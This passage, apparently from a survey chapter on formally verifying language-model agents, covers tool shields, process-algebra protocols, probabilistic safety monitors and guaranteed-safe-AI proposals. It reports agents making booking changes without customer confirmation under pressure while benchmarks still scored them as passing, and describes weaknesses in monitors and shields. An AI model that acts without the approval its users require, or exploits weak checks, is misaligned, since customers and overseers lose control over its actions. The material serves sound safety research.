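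Even if the software were perfect, the agent could describe a change misleadingly, invent a refund rule or reveal another passenger's details in a message. It could also look up bookings forever, because Desk never requires it to make progress.

### Enforcing a confirmation rule

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested a looser version of this rule. Concordat is a Python library that works much like a shield. At each step it offers the model only the tools that the protocol permits, and it rejects any other call before it takes effect. In CSP, the protocol in the experiment would look roughly like this:

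```
Chatting  = (lookup → Chatting)  □ (other → Chatting) □ (yes → Confirmed)
          □ (transfer → Stop)
Confirmed = (lookup → Confirmed) □ (other → Chatting) □ (yes → Confirmed)
          □ (change → Confirmed) □ (transfer → Stop)
```

Here *yes* is any customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", *other* is any other customer message, and *transfer* hands the customer over to a human.

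The 50 tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to respond impatiently to the first request for confirmation instead of saying yes. The standard agent had the confirmation rule in its prompt but could use every tool at any time.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
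| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The differences in passed runs are not statistically significant. In the cooperative Haiku runs, neither agent broke the rule, so a test without pressure would not have revealed the problem. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave it full marks in 8 of them because the bookings ended up as expected.

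The zeros in the table follow from the design because Concordat and the scoring use the same test for a "yes". The CSP version shows that this test is weak. It permits ⟨yes, change, change⟩, in which one yes covers two changes, and even a customer's yes to a question about luggage allows every change. Sikaroudi notes that the test would also accept "yes, but not that one", and recommends a button for real use.

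Blocking the agent's tools also affected what it did next. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent was refused several times and then transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking, and with GPT-4.1 the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one. But both the model and the instructions had changed, so the experiment does not show which helped.

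Concordat also checks agents that developers build by extending old ones. It hides the new agent's extra steps and requires what remains to be a possible run of the original, which is close to trace refinement. For example, it rejects a refund agent whose new "instant refund" tool skips the original's identity check and human approval.

### Choosing the events

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) applies the π-calculus to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The π-calculus is a process algebra that extends CCS by letting processes send each other new communication channels. Schlapbach models a tool that changes data as a process that receives a call, waits for an approval message, and then executes or cancels. Schlapbach states that such a tool never executes without approval, but labels this theorem "preliminary".

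Schlapbach also presents a proof that tools from an older research framework behave equivalently to their MCP translations. In the older framework, a tool can have a flag that makes approval compulsory, and the translation drops this flag. The two versions still count as equivalent because the proof compares only events and the rules model approval as a condition, so the proof's usefulness depends on what is modelled as an event.

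Other faults are visible before an agent runs. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small programming language for combining agents, with probabilistic choice and a limit on how often an agent may repeat its loop. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a theory of functions, rather than on process algebra. Computer-checked proofs show that the bounded loops always end. A tool based on this language flagged 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub as incomplete. Only 54% of its warnings were correct when it read just the configuration files, compared with at least 96% on a smaller sample when it also read the program code.

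### Protocols between cooperating agents

CSP has a longer record with agents that are not language models. *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Luckcuck and Cardoso, 2021) used it to check the software of a winning contest team. Each agent in the contest starts with its own map and takes its starting position as the origin. When two agents meet, they merge their maps, and one of them becomes the leader of all agents that share the merged map. Several merges can start at once, so the protocol needs rules for which agent has priority and when to cancel a merge.

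The CSP model has about 440 lines and took one person roughly a year of part-time work. With three agents, it has 1,597,190 states. The refinement checker FDR confirmed that the model can reproduce six known scenarios, never gets stuck in endless internal activity, and is deterministic. No check took more than nine seconds. With a fourth agent, each scenario took about 97 seconds longer, and the exhaustive checks used all 8 GB of memory.

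Luckcuck and Cardoso also checked whether all the maps end up merged. They used the protocol as the specification and a simple process that announces success as the system. By their own definition of refinement, this shows that the agents *can* finish merging. Showing that they always do would require swapping the two roles.

The model contains no maps, so agents that combine two maps with the wrong coordinates would still pass. *MLFC* (2021), a later paper by the same team, notes that the model also leaves out how agents decide what to do. A CSP model of language-model agents' messages would have the same limits, and leaving out how those agents decide is almost unavoidable.

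### Probabilistic models from logs

A protocol check does not determine how often an agent fails at its task or gets into danger. Several recent projects estimate this by learning Markov chains or MDPs, rather than process-algebra terms, from records of the agent's behaviour.

AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP while the agent works. The developer defines the states by hand, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs programs. AgentGuard counts the transitions between these states and repeatedly passes the updated model to the model checker Storm. It is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its predictions' accuracy.

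Koohestani proposes predicting the agent's success with Pmax, the highest probability of success that any scheduler can achieve. This can overstate the agent's chances. Suppose the agent searches the code 75% of the time, which leads to a fix with probability 0.4, and otherwise looks for similar functions, which leads to a fix with probability 0.8. The agent succeeds with probability 0.75 · 0.4 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.5, but Pmax is 0.8, because the best scheduler always looks for similar functions. To predict what this agent will do, the model has to include how often the agent picks each tool, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

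*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), learns such a chain. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It estimates the transition probabilities from earlier runs, adding 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible. If a state has two possible successors and 30 visits never led to the dangerous one, the dangerous successor gets an estimated probability of 1/32, or about 3%, instead of 0. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

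In a simulated household with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevented 94% of the unsafe behaviour, but it also blocked 82% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Warnings were a better compromise, although the agent could ignore them.

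Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned of one collision 38.66 seconds in advance but raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of the same collision 12.57 seconds in advance.

PRISM's answers are correct for the learned chain, but the chain is a rough estimate. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per task. By their analysis, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be within ten percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects its next step, which is doubtful for an agent that remembers a whole conversation. The chain also describes the agent as it behaved without warnings, so its predictions may not hold once a warning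 has changed the prompt.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learn the states from the agent's runs instead of choosing them by hand. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and their results into categories, and an automata-learning algorithm then builds a Markov chain from the categorised runs. They applied this to an agent that tries to break into vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. On one machine, after the agent discovered that it could run any command as administrator, it used this ability immediately in only 30% of cases.

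This explains the agent's habits well but is weak evidence about its risks. Even if all 20 runs had reached that point exactly once, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between 12% and 54%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) addresses this weakness by testing how well a chain fits the recorded runs and calculating uncertainty intervals for the chain's predictions.

Some monitors depend on detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a message leaks personal data only if two filters both miss it, and each misses 2% of such messages. If their mistakes are independent, both filters miss 0.04% of these messages, but if they miss the same ones, both miss 2%. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the mistakes are correlated. The error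 rates of the individual detectors must still be obtained separately.

### Models written by language models

Language models can also write the formal models. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns an English description into CSP#, the language that PCSP# extends with probabilistic choice. One language model plans the variables and actions, another writes the code, and the model checker PAT tests the result against the user's requirements. If a test fails, the program uses PAT's counterexample to repair the CSP# model, up to five times.

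In one example, a car must never drive without a driver. PAT found a trace in which the owner starts the engine, gets out, and the car then drives off. The fix suggested in the repair step is to add a condition that the driver must be inside.

Zuo and colleagues tested PAT-Agent on 40 systems. Single language models that wrote the code directly, without planning or repair, met all the requirements for 37.5% to 52.5% of the systems. PAT-Agent reached 75% before repair and 100% after, taking a median of about four minutes per system. The language models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably need fewer repairs.

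These percentages show how often PAT's answers match those the user expected. The repair loop changes the model until they match, which is appropriate if the model is a design that engineers will then follow. It is dangerous if the model describes something that already exists. For example, adding a condition to the model of a car could remove a real fault from the model while leaving it in the car.

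A user study tested PAT-Agent more independently by comparing participants' models with reference requirements. The results were correct for 97% of these requirements when participants used PAT-Agent, and for 66% when they could use any other tool, including language models. PAT-Agent does not yet write probabilistic models, which Zuo and colleagues leave to future work, so it cannot produce the PCSP# environments that reinforcement learning would need.

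### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to specify an AI system's effects as well as its protocol. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The check of the crossing robot has the same structure on a small scale, with the process Road as the world model, a PCTL formula as the specification, and a model checker as the verifier.

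Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme around this idea. Under the programme's plan, experts would write world models and specifications in a shared language, and software would check proofs about them. The language had to express both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Probabilistic process algebras also combine these two, but the plan did not require CSP or CCS.

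Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete model of the world, only one detailed enough for the specification and for where the system will operate. The model must include every future effect relevant to the specification, but where feasible it can err on the side of caution by allowing more than could really happen. The interval models and catch-all events described earlier do this.

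This answer is convincing for a system with few ways to affect the world. The booking protocol is an extreme case, because its model lets the agent and the customer do almost anything and the guarantee still holds. The answer is much less convincing for an agent that writes to people. A cautious model would have to allow a reader to do anything after a message, including something harmful, so only an agent that sends no messages would have a useful guarantee. To get a better bound, the designer has to make an assumption about how people react and support it with evidence. A narrower agent, such as one that may send only messages from a fixed list, would need a much weaker assumption.

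### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted them, but this is changing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. A small program checks every step and rejects any that do not follow, so nobody has to trust the agents.

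Such agents could remove many of the obstacles in this field. FDR examines states one by one, so it ran out of memory when the map-merging model had four agents. A general proof could cover any number of agents without listing their states. AI agents could also look for the certificates and component assumptions that people now have to find by hand, and translate requirements into CSP in far less than the year that the map-merging model took. Even where a problem is undecidable, AI agents may find proofs for the cases that matter.

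It is harder to make sure that a proof is about the right thing. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can compare this with the formal version and check that they match. But there is no agreed definition of "the agent does not mislead customers". AI agents can suggest definitions and find examples that the definitions classify differently, but people still have to decide which definition expresses what they want.

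The theorem also isn't about the physical world, whereas a safety proof has the form "if the world behaves like this model, harm is unlikely". Better provers make it easier to derive the conclusion from the model, but they do not test whether the model is true. A false model can even make the proof easier. For example, if customers in the model always understand what they approve, it is trivial to prove that they never approve a change by mistake. An automated search for a model that passes verification, such as PAT-Agent's repair loop, could therefore produce one that is too optimistic.

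Testing that assumption would mean finding out what customers thought they were agreeing to when they approved changes. To show at 95% confidence that they misunderstand fewer than 1% of the changes they approve, the airline would need about 300 checked approvals with no misunderstandings.
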